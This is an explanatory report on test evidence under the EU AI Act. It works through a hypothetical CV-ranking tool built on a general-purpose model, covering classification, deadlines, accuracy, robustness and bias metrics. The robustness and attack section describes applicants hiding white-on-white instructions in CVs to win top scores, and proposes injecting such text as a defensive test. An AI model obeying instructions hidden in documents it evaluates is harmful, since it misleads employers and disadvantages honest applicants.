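# Test evidence under the EU AI Act for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk

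## Which duties apply to a system and which to a model

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages, with the last main group starting in 2028. The Act bans a few practices, requires companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, and places no specific duties on most AI products. It places heavier duties, including testing, on two groups of companies. Those that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, lending or medical devices must show that the product is accurate and robust and that bias is under control. Those that develop the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Gemini, must look for much larger-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

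The two sets of duties were added at different stages. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation that sorted AI by risk. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The final law regulates systems by the risks their use poses and models by their capabilities, and one product can contain both.

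### The system, the model and who answers for each

An AI system is a working product or service that infers outputs, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, from inputs. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems as a component. According to recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles), models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission quotes this recital in its FAQ on the Act to explain that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

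For example, a software firm might sell a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a job description and a few hundred CVs, and the tool lists the applicants in order of suitability, with a score beside each name. The tool reads the CVs using a large general-purpose language model that the Act treats as carrying systemic risk. The firm pays another company for access to this model and did not train it. The firm wrote everything else: the screens that recruiters use, the instructions sent to the model with each CV, the code that turns the model's answers into scores, and some checks on the output. Recruiters can overrule the list, though with that many applicants they mostly read from the top. The ranking can change if the firm rewrites its instructions or scoring code, even if the model stays the same.

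Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The software firm is the provider of the tool, and the model company is the provider of the model. The software firm is also a downstream provider, the Act's term for a provider whose system contains an AI model, often one made by another company. The employer is a deployer because it uses the tool. The European Commission explains that an employer that only buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market does not become the model's provider and need not check the model's compliance.

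A system's intended purpose is the use, context and conditions that its provider specifies. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), authorities look for it in the instructions for use, the sales material, the provider's public statements and the technical documentation. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk, and it is later the standard for judging the system's performance. No equivalent concept determines the status of a general-purpose model.

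The European Commission published those draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the closest thing to an official reading of the classification rules. One of their worked examples is almost the same as the hiring tool.

### Classifying the hiring tool

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first concerns products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that the product meets the legal requirements. The hiring tool is software for recruiters and is not part of any such product, so it is not high-risk on this ground.

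Annex III lists eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, with a closed list of uses in each. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular systems that place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. In its draft chapter on Annex III, the European Commission describes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters keep full discretion to override the tool, but the Commission still classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. Human oversight does not take a system out of Annex III, because it is itself one of the duties that a high-risk system must meet.

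There is a real way out, in Article 6(3), for systems that do one of four modest jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate files;
- improving the result of something a human has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing documents.

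The hiring tool appears to meet none of the four conditions. In the Commission's reading, a system that scores or ranks its inputs does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that evaluates the individual case does more than preparatory work. The other two conditions require a human assessment that is already complete, but the tool runs before any recruiter has formed a view.

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the list is only a suggested reading order, because the system profiles applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles natural persons. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. The system meets this definition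 because it automatically processes CVs, which are personal data, to produce suitability scores that predict how applicants would do the job.

The exemption is for systems that do not materially influence a decision, so a provider would normally defend it by showing that recruiters give the output little weight. That evidence does not matter if the system profiles people. The software firm should therefore check for profiling first, because profiling makes the four conditions irrelevant. The Commission classified its own ranking example as high-risk based only on its influence on decisions, without needing the profiling rule.

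Software that converts CVs from one file format to another, or sorts degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight, may be exempt from the high-risk rules because its task is preparatory. A generator of job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already fixed the tasks and the required qualifications, but not if it works out the qualifications itself or goes on to assess CVs against them. A provider cannot gain the exemption by splitting up a product, because the European Commission treats a CV reader and a scoring module as a single system if together they shape the decision about a person. It treats AI agents that act in concert the same way. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to a national authority on request.

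### Classifying the model underneath

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, whether or not it is used in hiring. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to those capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

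Capability is hard to establish before a model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a rough sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose at all. Companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so they can estimate the figure before a large training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

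A provider can contest the presumption with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it generally cannot rely on its safeguards. In the European Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, only at an acceptable level. A test showing that the released product refuses dangerous requests is therefore evidence of how well the provider manages the risk, but it doesn't help establish whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The duties apply from the moment the model has high-impact capabilities, or the law presumes that it has them, and they continue while the Commission considers the objection.

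Those duties are in Article 55. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers usually show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code"). A provider that prefers another method must persuade the Commission that the method is adequate.

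Both tiers cover fundamental rights, which can cause confusion. Suppose the hiring tool marks women down. That harms fundamental rights, and lawmakers wrote the high-risk requirements to address such bias, which they list first, along with unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. It is much harder to call the bias a systemic risk in the Act's sense. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a far weaker model or a crude statistical formula could produce the same bias.

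The software firm would become a model provider by adapting the model to its own data only if the adaptation changed the model significantly. The European Commission's rough test is whether the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. If the firm cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning on several thousand CVs uses far less than either amount, and the Commission expects that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

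### When one company has both sets of duties

If the model company released its own hiring tool, it would have to provide both kinds of evidence, from tests of how the tool ranks applicants and tests of what harm people could do with the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed who supervises such systems. When one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, now has sole authority over the system too. The exceptions cover Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions, but they do not include hiring. The AI Office would therefore supervise the model company's hiring tool, while a national market surveillance authority supervises an identical tool from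 the software firm.

A company can also end up with both sets of duties without setting out to. Many model companies sell a general-purpose AI system, such as a chat assistant. Under the European Commission's draft, high-risk uses are part of the assistant's intended purpose if the company presents it as good for nearly anything and does not consistently rule those uses out. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows it, for example by showing recruiters sifting candidates. If that passage remains after the consultation, a fair number of ordinary assistants could count as high-risk systems, and their makers would have to test them as such or narrow their marketing.

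Suppose instead that the maker clearly excludes hiring, but another firm turns the assistant into a candidate ranker. That firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The maker normally has to help the new provider with documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

A different rule covers the software firm in the example, which bought access to a model. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the firm and the model company to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Article 53 also requires the model company to give downstream providers documentation on what its model can and cannot do. The software firm will therefore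 get some information about the model by law, and how much more it gets depends on the contract.

### The timetable, and the evidence that exists so far

The 2026 amending regulation, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. Its recitals give the reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with a long-stop 16 months after the original date for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I. Parliament and Council dropped the link and made the long-stops the actual dates, a fixed timeline that the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lays out for businesses. Duties for general-purpose models did not move, as another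 law firm, Steptoe, notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The dates now run as follows:

- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's power to enforce those duties began.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk duties start for Annex III systems, the hiring tool among them.
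- 2 August 2028: the high-risk duties start for Annex I systems.
- 2 August 2030: older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply, whether or not their design has changed.

The European Commission counts every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. A version released under a new name in 2026 may therefore count as a model that was already on the market before August 2025, in which case its provider has until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this applies, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

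If a type of high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, they do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. If the software firm sells its first copy in 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling the tool to private employers without a conformity assessment. Few firms leave such a product unchanged for long, though the amendment does not settle whether swapping the underlying model is a significant change. This example assumes that the firm launches a redesigned tool in 2028 and has to comply in full.

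As of December 2026, there is more test evidence for general-purpose models with systemic risk than for high-risk systems. For sixteen months, providers of these models have had a legal duty to evaluate them, except for those still in the transition period, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty for the last four. Early evaluations may still fall short of what the Code describes, because the Commission accepted that some providers could not carry out all of it at once and promised to treat them as acting in good faith during the first year.

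No provider of a high-risk system has yet had to complete a conformity assessment under the Act. A vendor of hiring software may have test results, but it produced them for its customers, for its own engineers or to comply with other laws, such as those against discrimination. The high-risk rules do not yet require it to have any. A new Article 4a already lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where other data would not suffice. Parliament and Council made it apply early so that firms could prepare. An employer who asks for test evidence today may receive the model company's published evaluations and very little about how the tool ranks applicants.

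| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the tests | The finished system, in the use its provider specifies | The model itself: what it can do and what it tends to do |
| Harm in view | Harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights of the people the system affects | Large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through many products |
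| Who tests or checks | The provider; for some biometric systems and many Annex I products, also a notified body (an officially designated independent assessor) | The model's provider, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who receives the result | The notified body, if there is one; the national market surveillance authority on request, or the AI Office where one group made both model and system | The AI Office; signatories of the Code send it a Model Report |

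## Testing a high-risk system for accuracy, robustness and bias

If the software firm launches its redesigned hiring tool in 2028, it will need test results that satisfy three articles of the Act. Article 9, on risk management, requires the firm to test the tool before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 covers the quality of the test data and requires the firm to look for bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the tool's life. None of these articles sets a numerical pass mark, so the firm must choose its own metrics and thresholds before testing and be able to defend them.

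### Purpose, metrics and thresholds

The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A purpose such as "helps recruiters find talent" is too vague to test properly. If the provider instead writes that the tool scores applicants for junior office jobs from CVs in English or German, and marks everyone above a fixed score as "recommended", the tester knows which CVs to collect and what counts as an output.

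The firm must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. Even if the instructions tell recruiters to look at every applicant, some will open only the recommended CVs. The firm should therefore assume that no recruiter will review an applicant the tool does not recommend.

The next choice is the metric. Each applicant in the test is either qualified or not, and the tool either recommends them or passes them over. A true positive is a qualified applicant whom the tool recommends, and a false negative is a qualified applicant whom it passes over. A false positive is an unqualified applicant whom it recommends. The most common metrics are ratios of these counts:

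- accuracy: the share of all applicants whom the tool gets right, either way;
- precision: the share of recommended applicants who are qualified;
- recall: the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends.

Accuracy alone can mislead when the cases a system looks for are rare. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app that its makers advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program answering "no melanoma" every time could score about as well across the whole population. Similarly, if only five of 500 job applicants are suitable, a hiring tool that recommends nobody is 99% accurate.

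Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. An employer may care most about false positives, which waste recruiters' time, but a false negative denies a qualified person the chance of a job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call such decisions "techno-normative", because a technical setting contains a judgement about how much each party's harm should count. They see the same problem in combined scores such as F1, which merges precision and recall into one number. Outsiders can't easily work out the weights from that number, so reporting the parts separately is usually better.

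Article 9(8) requires the firm to define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before it tests, because someone who already has the results can usually find a metric that makes the product look good. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) cites research on this practice in fairness testing, where it is called "fairness hacking". The Act does not explain "probabilistic". A sensible reading is that the firm should also state how sure it must be that the metric's true value meets the threshold, since any test covers only a sample of applicants.

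For this example, the firm writes down four thresholds:

- overall accuracy of at least 85%;
- recall of at least 85% in every group it examines;
- a difference in recall between groups of no more than 5 percentage points;
- a fall in accuracy of no more than 3 points when CVs arrive in an unfamiliar layout.

### Arguing that a level is appropriate

The firm still has to explain why 85% is enough. In Article 15, "accuracy" means more than the metric of the same name. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues trace this to the European Commission's request for technical standards, which describes accuracy as the system's capability to do the task it was built for. The provider must judge that capability against the intended purpose, the risks to people and the state of the art. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics.

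The firm can reasonably start by comparing the tool with people doing the same job, but it has to decide whether to compare it with an average recruiter or a very good one, and whether the tool must outperform them on every metric. The standard should also depend on the tool's role. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' medical example, software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements a general practitioner could be acceptable at a lower level. By the same logic, a hiring tool that selects which CVs a recruiter will read needs a stricter standard than one that gives a second opinion after the recruiter has read them all.

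The Serbian standards body ISS lists a European draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, whose comment period closed in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe how to select metrics, measure them and document the result. They doubt that it will specify how many errors are acceptable, because experts disagree on that even within a single field, and standards bodies tend to avoid such value judgements.

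In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority, rather than the provider, set two values for a given use: δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variation within which the system must stay reliable. The developer then tests the system on random samples and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than δ.

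The calculation uses a method called RoMA, which makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records, for each copy, the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do, standard formulas give the probability that a random alteration causes an error. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this over many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the probability that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²) for n independent trials.

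The inequality also works for pass-or-fail trials. Suppose an authority allows a change in a CV's layout to alter the tool's verdict at most 5% of the time. The firm reformats 2,000 CVs, and 90 verdicts change, or 4.5%. At 99% confidence the margin is √(ln 100 / 4,000), about 3.4 points, so the upper bound is 7.9% and the tool fails. It would have passed if the authority had allowed 10%. To pass at 5% with 2,000 CVs, the tool could change no more than about 32 verdicts.

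The scheme is attractive because anyone with access to the tool could repeat the test and confirm or overturn the result without seeing inside the model. But the Act does not give any authority the job of setting δ, and the method's formal guarantee does not always hold. RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons. When researchers applied it to language models and added random typing errors, however, the confidence scores often failed the normality check on which the guarantee depends. In one such case the estimates were still within 0.2 points of the true value, so the method may be useful even without the guarantee.

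Levy and Perl's worked example is less convincing. It limits an emergency braking system to one failure in a billion hours, a standard borrowed from aviation. To get a margin that small from Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence, a tester would need roughly 2 × 10^18 samples. The method makes more sense for hiring, where error rates of a few per cent are realistic. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude fairness and deliberate attacks.

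Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. This is largely compatible with the certification proposal, because δ could differ from one use to another. The disagreement is over who should choose δ. Under current law the provider does, and the hiring firm could still publish its own δ and ε before testing, which would let others check its claim.

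### Building the test set

The Act distinguishes validation data, which developers use while tuning a system, from testing data, which they use for an independent evaluation before sale. The distinction matters for a tool built on a language model even if the firm trains nothing. Each time its engineers rewrite the model's instructions and check the effect on a batch of CVs, they are tuning the tool to that batch, so the final test needs CVs they haven't used for tuning.

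Under Article 10, test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the places and circumstances in which customers will use the system. American CVs, for example, would be poor test data for a tool sold in Germany. If a firm trains no model, Article 10(6) applies these rules to its testing data alone.

Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in each part of the data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A set can have the right shares of women and of older people and still contain hardly any older women, so a tester could miss poor performance for them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also recommend considering which records to keep together when splitting the data. In their melanoma example, all pictures of one patient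 may belong on the same side of the split. For the hiring tool, that would mean keeping all of one person's applications together.

Suppose the firm collects 2,000 applications, 1,600 from group A and 400 from group B, the usual proportions among its customers' applicants. Half of each group is qualified. That leaves only 200 qualified people in group B, enough to measure a recall of 75% to within about 6 points either way. With 50 people the margin would be 12 points, and a 3-point margin would require about 800. The firm could deliberately collect extra applications from group B and then reweight the results when calculating overall figures.

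Somebody also has to decide who is qualified, and this may be the weakest part of the testing. Hiring has no test that settles the question the way a biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous. If the firm uses its customers' past decisions as the correct answers, a tool that copies the prejudices of past recruiters will score highly. A panel that judges applicants against written job requirements, without seeing their names, is a better source, but its members will disagree on some cases, and the firm should record how often.

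### Measuring accuracy

The firm runs the test and gets these results:

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Qualified, recommended (true positives) | 720 | 150 | 870 |
| Qualified, passed over (false negatives) | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Unqualified, recommended (false positives) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unqualified, passed over (true negatives) | 720 | 180 | 900 |
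| Accuracy | 90% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| Precision | 90% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Recall | 90% | 75% | 87% |

Overall accuracy is (870 + 900) / 2,000, or 88.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 points. Even the bottom of that range is above the firm's 85% threshold. The firm could also estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the same 2,000 results and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

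The overall figure is a poor measure of accuracy for group B, which makes up a fifth of the sample. If the tool had been right about only 70% of group B, overall accuracy would still have been 86%. Annex IV deals with this by requiring accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, as well as an overall figure.

A comparison with people needs the same breakdown by group. Suppose experienced recruiters read the same CVs and find 82% of the qualified applicants in each group. The tool's overall recall of 87% is higher than theirs, but a qualified member of group B would have a better chance with the recruiters.

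### Robustness and cybersecurity

A file reader may run together the lines of a two-column CV, so the model receives jumbled text. Some applicants use white text on a white background to hide instructions telling the model to give them the top score. Either can produce a wrong result, but the Act treats them separately.

Robustness under Article 15(4) concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity under Article 15(5) concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues distinguish the two by intention, with robustness protecting against unintentional causes and cybersecurity against deliberate ones. The jumbled columns are therefore a robustness problem, and the hidden text is a cybersecurity problem.

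The terminology can confuse engineers because machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to inputs crafted to fool a model, which the Act places under cybersecurity. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses "cybersecurity" in a broader sense that covers unintentional causes as well as deliberate attacks, yet the AI Act accepts certificates under that law as evidence of cybersecurity.

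The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the law, also shows a difference in the required levels. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness standard is slightly stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own product than over attackers. Even so, Article 9 allows some remaining risk and calls for a balance between the requirements.

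#### The reformatting test

To test robustness, the firm takes the same 2,000 CVs and changes only their appearance, using two-column layouts, tables, unusual fonts and scanned pages. Accuracy falls from 88.5% to 84%. Engineers commonly measure robustness as the drop in accuracy from clean to altered data, which is 4.5 points here. The firm had set a limit of 3 points, so the tool fails the robustness test.

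The size of the fall depends on the metric. A drop of 4.5 points means 90 more errors. Suppose all 90 are qualified applicants whom the tool now passes over, because it can no longer find their experience on the page. The results then look like this:

| Metric | Original CVs | Reformatted CVs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89.7% | 88.6% | 1.1 points |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 84% | 4.5 points |
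| Recall | 87% | 78% | 9 points |

A firm that reported only precision could describe the tool as almost unaffected by layout, even though its recall fell twice as much as its accuracy. Nolte and colleagues warn of this effect and want official guidance on which accuracy measure to use when testing robustness. Until there is some, it is sensible to use the same metrics for the clean and the altered data, and to choose them before either test.

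The firm should also break the altered results down by group. If 60 of the 90 extra errors fall in group A and 30 in group B, recall drops to 82.5% in group A and 60% in group B. The gap between the groups grows from 15 points to 22.5, although overall accuracy falls by the same 4.5 points.

Finding the cause requires examining each component of the system. Most research on robustness concerns models, whereas Article 15 applies to whole systems. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. The hiring firm could copy the text from the reformatted CVs by hand and give it directly to the model. If accuracy returns to 88.5%, the fault lies in the file reader, which the firm can replace without changing the model.

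#### Consistency over time

The Act also requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle but doesn't specify how to measure it. One option is to repeat the test at intervals and calculate how much the results vary. For the hiring tool, the firm could submit the same CVs several times on one day, since language models can give different answers to identical inputs. It could also resubmit them whenever the model company changes its model. Nolte and colleagues note that some variation is unavoidable and that nobody has defined how much is too much.

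If the firm let the tool learn from recruiters' decisions, it could create a feedback loop. The tool would get data mostly on people it had recommended and very little on good applicants it had passed over, so its early mistakes could become entrenched. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to remove or reduce this risk. Nolte and colleagues think systems that do not keep learning may still have to deal with such loops under the general accuracy requirement.

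#### Testing against attack

Article 15(5) lists attacks including tampering with training data, corrupting pre-trained components, crafting inputs that cause mistakes, and extracting confidential information. To test the tool against crafted inputs, the firm could insert hidden instructions into the CVs of unqualified applicants and count how many move above the recommendation score. It could also try to make the tool reveal other people's applications. These tests have a narrower aim than the adversarial testing of general-purpose models.

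Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that also falls under Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, and meets certain conditions of that law counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The amendment does not extend this to accuracy or robustness, so the reformatting test would still be necessary.

### Testing for bias

Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires them to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Checking the data alone would not be enough for the hiring tool, because a balanced set of CVs can still produce unequal recommendations. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods,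 therefore combines a search for gaps in the data with fairness metrics across protected groups.

The Act does not say which fairness metrics to use. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that the choice falls to providers, to the standards bodies and ultimately to the interpretation of EU non-discrimination law. A standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, appears as a draft in the AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* entry. For a tool that recommends people, most of the candidate measures rest on three rates, each calculated separately for every group:

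- selection rate: the share of all applicants whom the tool recommends;
- true positive rate: the share of qualified applicants whom it recommends, which is the same thing as recall;
- false positive rate: the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists two of the competing fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires groups to have equal selection rates. Equalised odds requires them to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

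#### The hiring tool's results by group

The tool recommends 800 of the 1,600 applicants in group A (50%) and 170 of the 400 in group B (42.5%), so the ratio between the two selection rates is 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The tool passes, but this is not a test under the AI Act, and a pass is not conclusive even in the United States. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the US guidance also stresses the need for further statistical analysis.

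Given the sample size, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.75 to 0.96, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. The range does not include 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The true positive rates show the problem more clearly. The tool recommends 90% of the qualified applicants in group A and 75% of those in group B, a difference of 15 points, give or take about 6. Even the lower end of that range is above the 5 points that the firm had allowed. The tool recommended 150 qualified applicants from group B, 30 fewer than it would have at group A's rate. The false positive rate is 10% in both groups, so checking only that rate would not have revealed the problem.

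#### When fairness measures conflict

The three rates are linked. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

selection rate = (true positive rate × q) + (false positive rate × (1 − q))

A different tool might recommend 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, which would satisfy equalised odds. If half of group A is qualified but only 30% of group B, the selection rates are 50% and 34%. Their ratio is 0.68, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Precision is also unequal, since 90% of the recommended applicants in group A are qualified, against 79% in group B. The provider could equalise the selection rates by recommending more people from group B, but the error rates would then be unequal. As long as the groups differ in q and the tool makes some errors, it can't meet all of these criteria in any useful way.

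In such a case, a provider has to choose between the measures and give reasons for the choice. It should also ask why q differs, because the "qualified" label may reflect past discrimination or a requirement that has little to do with the job.

This conflict does not excuse the hiring firm's results. Half of each group in its test is qualified, so equal error rates would also produce equal selection rates. Its tool is worse at recognising qualified people in group B. The firm could lower the score needed for a recommendation in that group, but it would then recommend more unqualified applicants and treat people differently because of their group, which EU equality law generally forbids. It would do better to find the cause of the errors. For example, the model may undervalue foreign degrees or penalise career breaks. After changing the tool, the firm needs to test it on new CVs.

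#### Using sensitive data to find bias

The firm can calculate these rates only if it knows which group each person belongs to. This is fairly simple for sex and age, because EU data protection law does not class them as special categories of data. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories, which companies generally may not process without a specific legal ground.

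Before the 2026 amendment, Article 10(5) gave that permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can therefore use the permission to check how the tool treats its own applicants. The permission does not require these added groups to look for bias, but Article 10 does require it of the hiring firm, as the provider of a high-risk system.

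The processing must be strictly necessary. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for that limit in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Article 4a adds six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits restrict any re-use, and the firm applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes);
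- only authorised people have access, and the firm documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or can access them;
- the firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the firm's records explain why it needed these data.

The ban on sharing complicates testing for a tool that sends every CV to another company's model. The firm could keep the ethnicity labels on its own computers, send out only the CVs, and match the model's answers to the labels afterwards. But a CV can itself reveal someone's religion or health, so the firm might also have to remove such details or run the model in an environment that the model company cannot access.

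### Testing with invented applicants

The condition about synthetic data gives the firm a good reason to begin with fictional applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans.

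Each model played a hiring manager who saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer, to reduce random variation, and collected 24,024 pairs of decisions from each. For 13 of the models, they also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model and the oldest in the study, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding names, with a 95% range of 1.82 to 2.43. This gap is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment measured among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men over women by 1.92 points, while ten newer models favoured women,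 by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear difference.

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training, intended to make models behave better, overcorrected their bias. This fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. A bias result applies only to the model version tested. Even among OpenAI's models, results went from favouring White-sounding names in 2023 to favouring Black-sounding names in 2024, and then to no clear difference in 2026. If the hiring firm replaces the model inside its tool, it has to repeat the test and should look for bias in both directions.

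A model could have an average racial gap of zero and still change its decision with the applicant's name in many cases, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap, gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 favoured the White-sounding one, leaving a 3-point gap. To find out how much of this is plain instability, a tester could compare two names from the same list and see how often the answer changes.

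A firm that tests many groups will also find a few differences that look significant by chance. When Gao and colleagues applied a stricter standard to allow for this, two of the nine racial gaps in favour of Black-sounding names were no longer significant.

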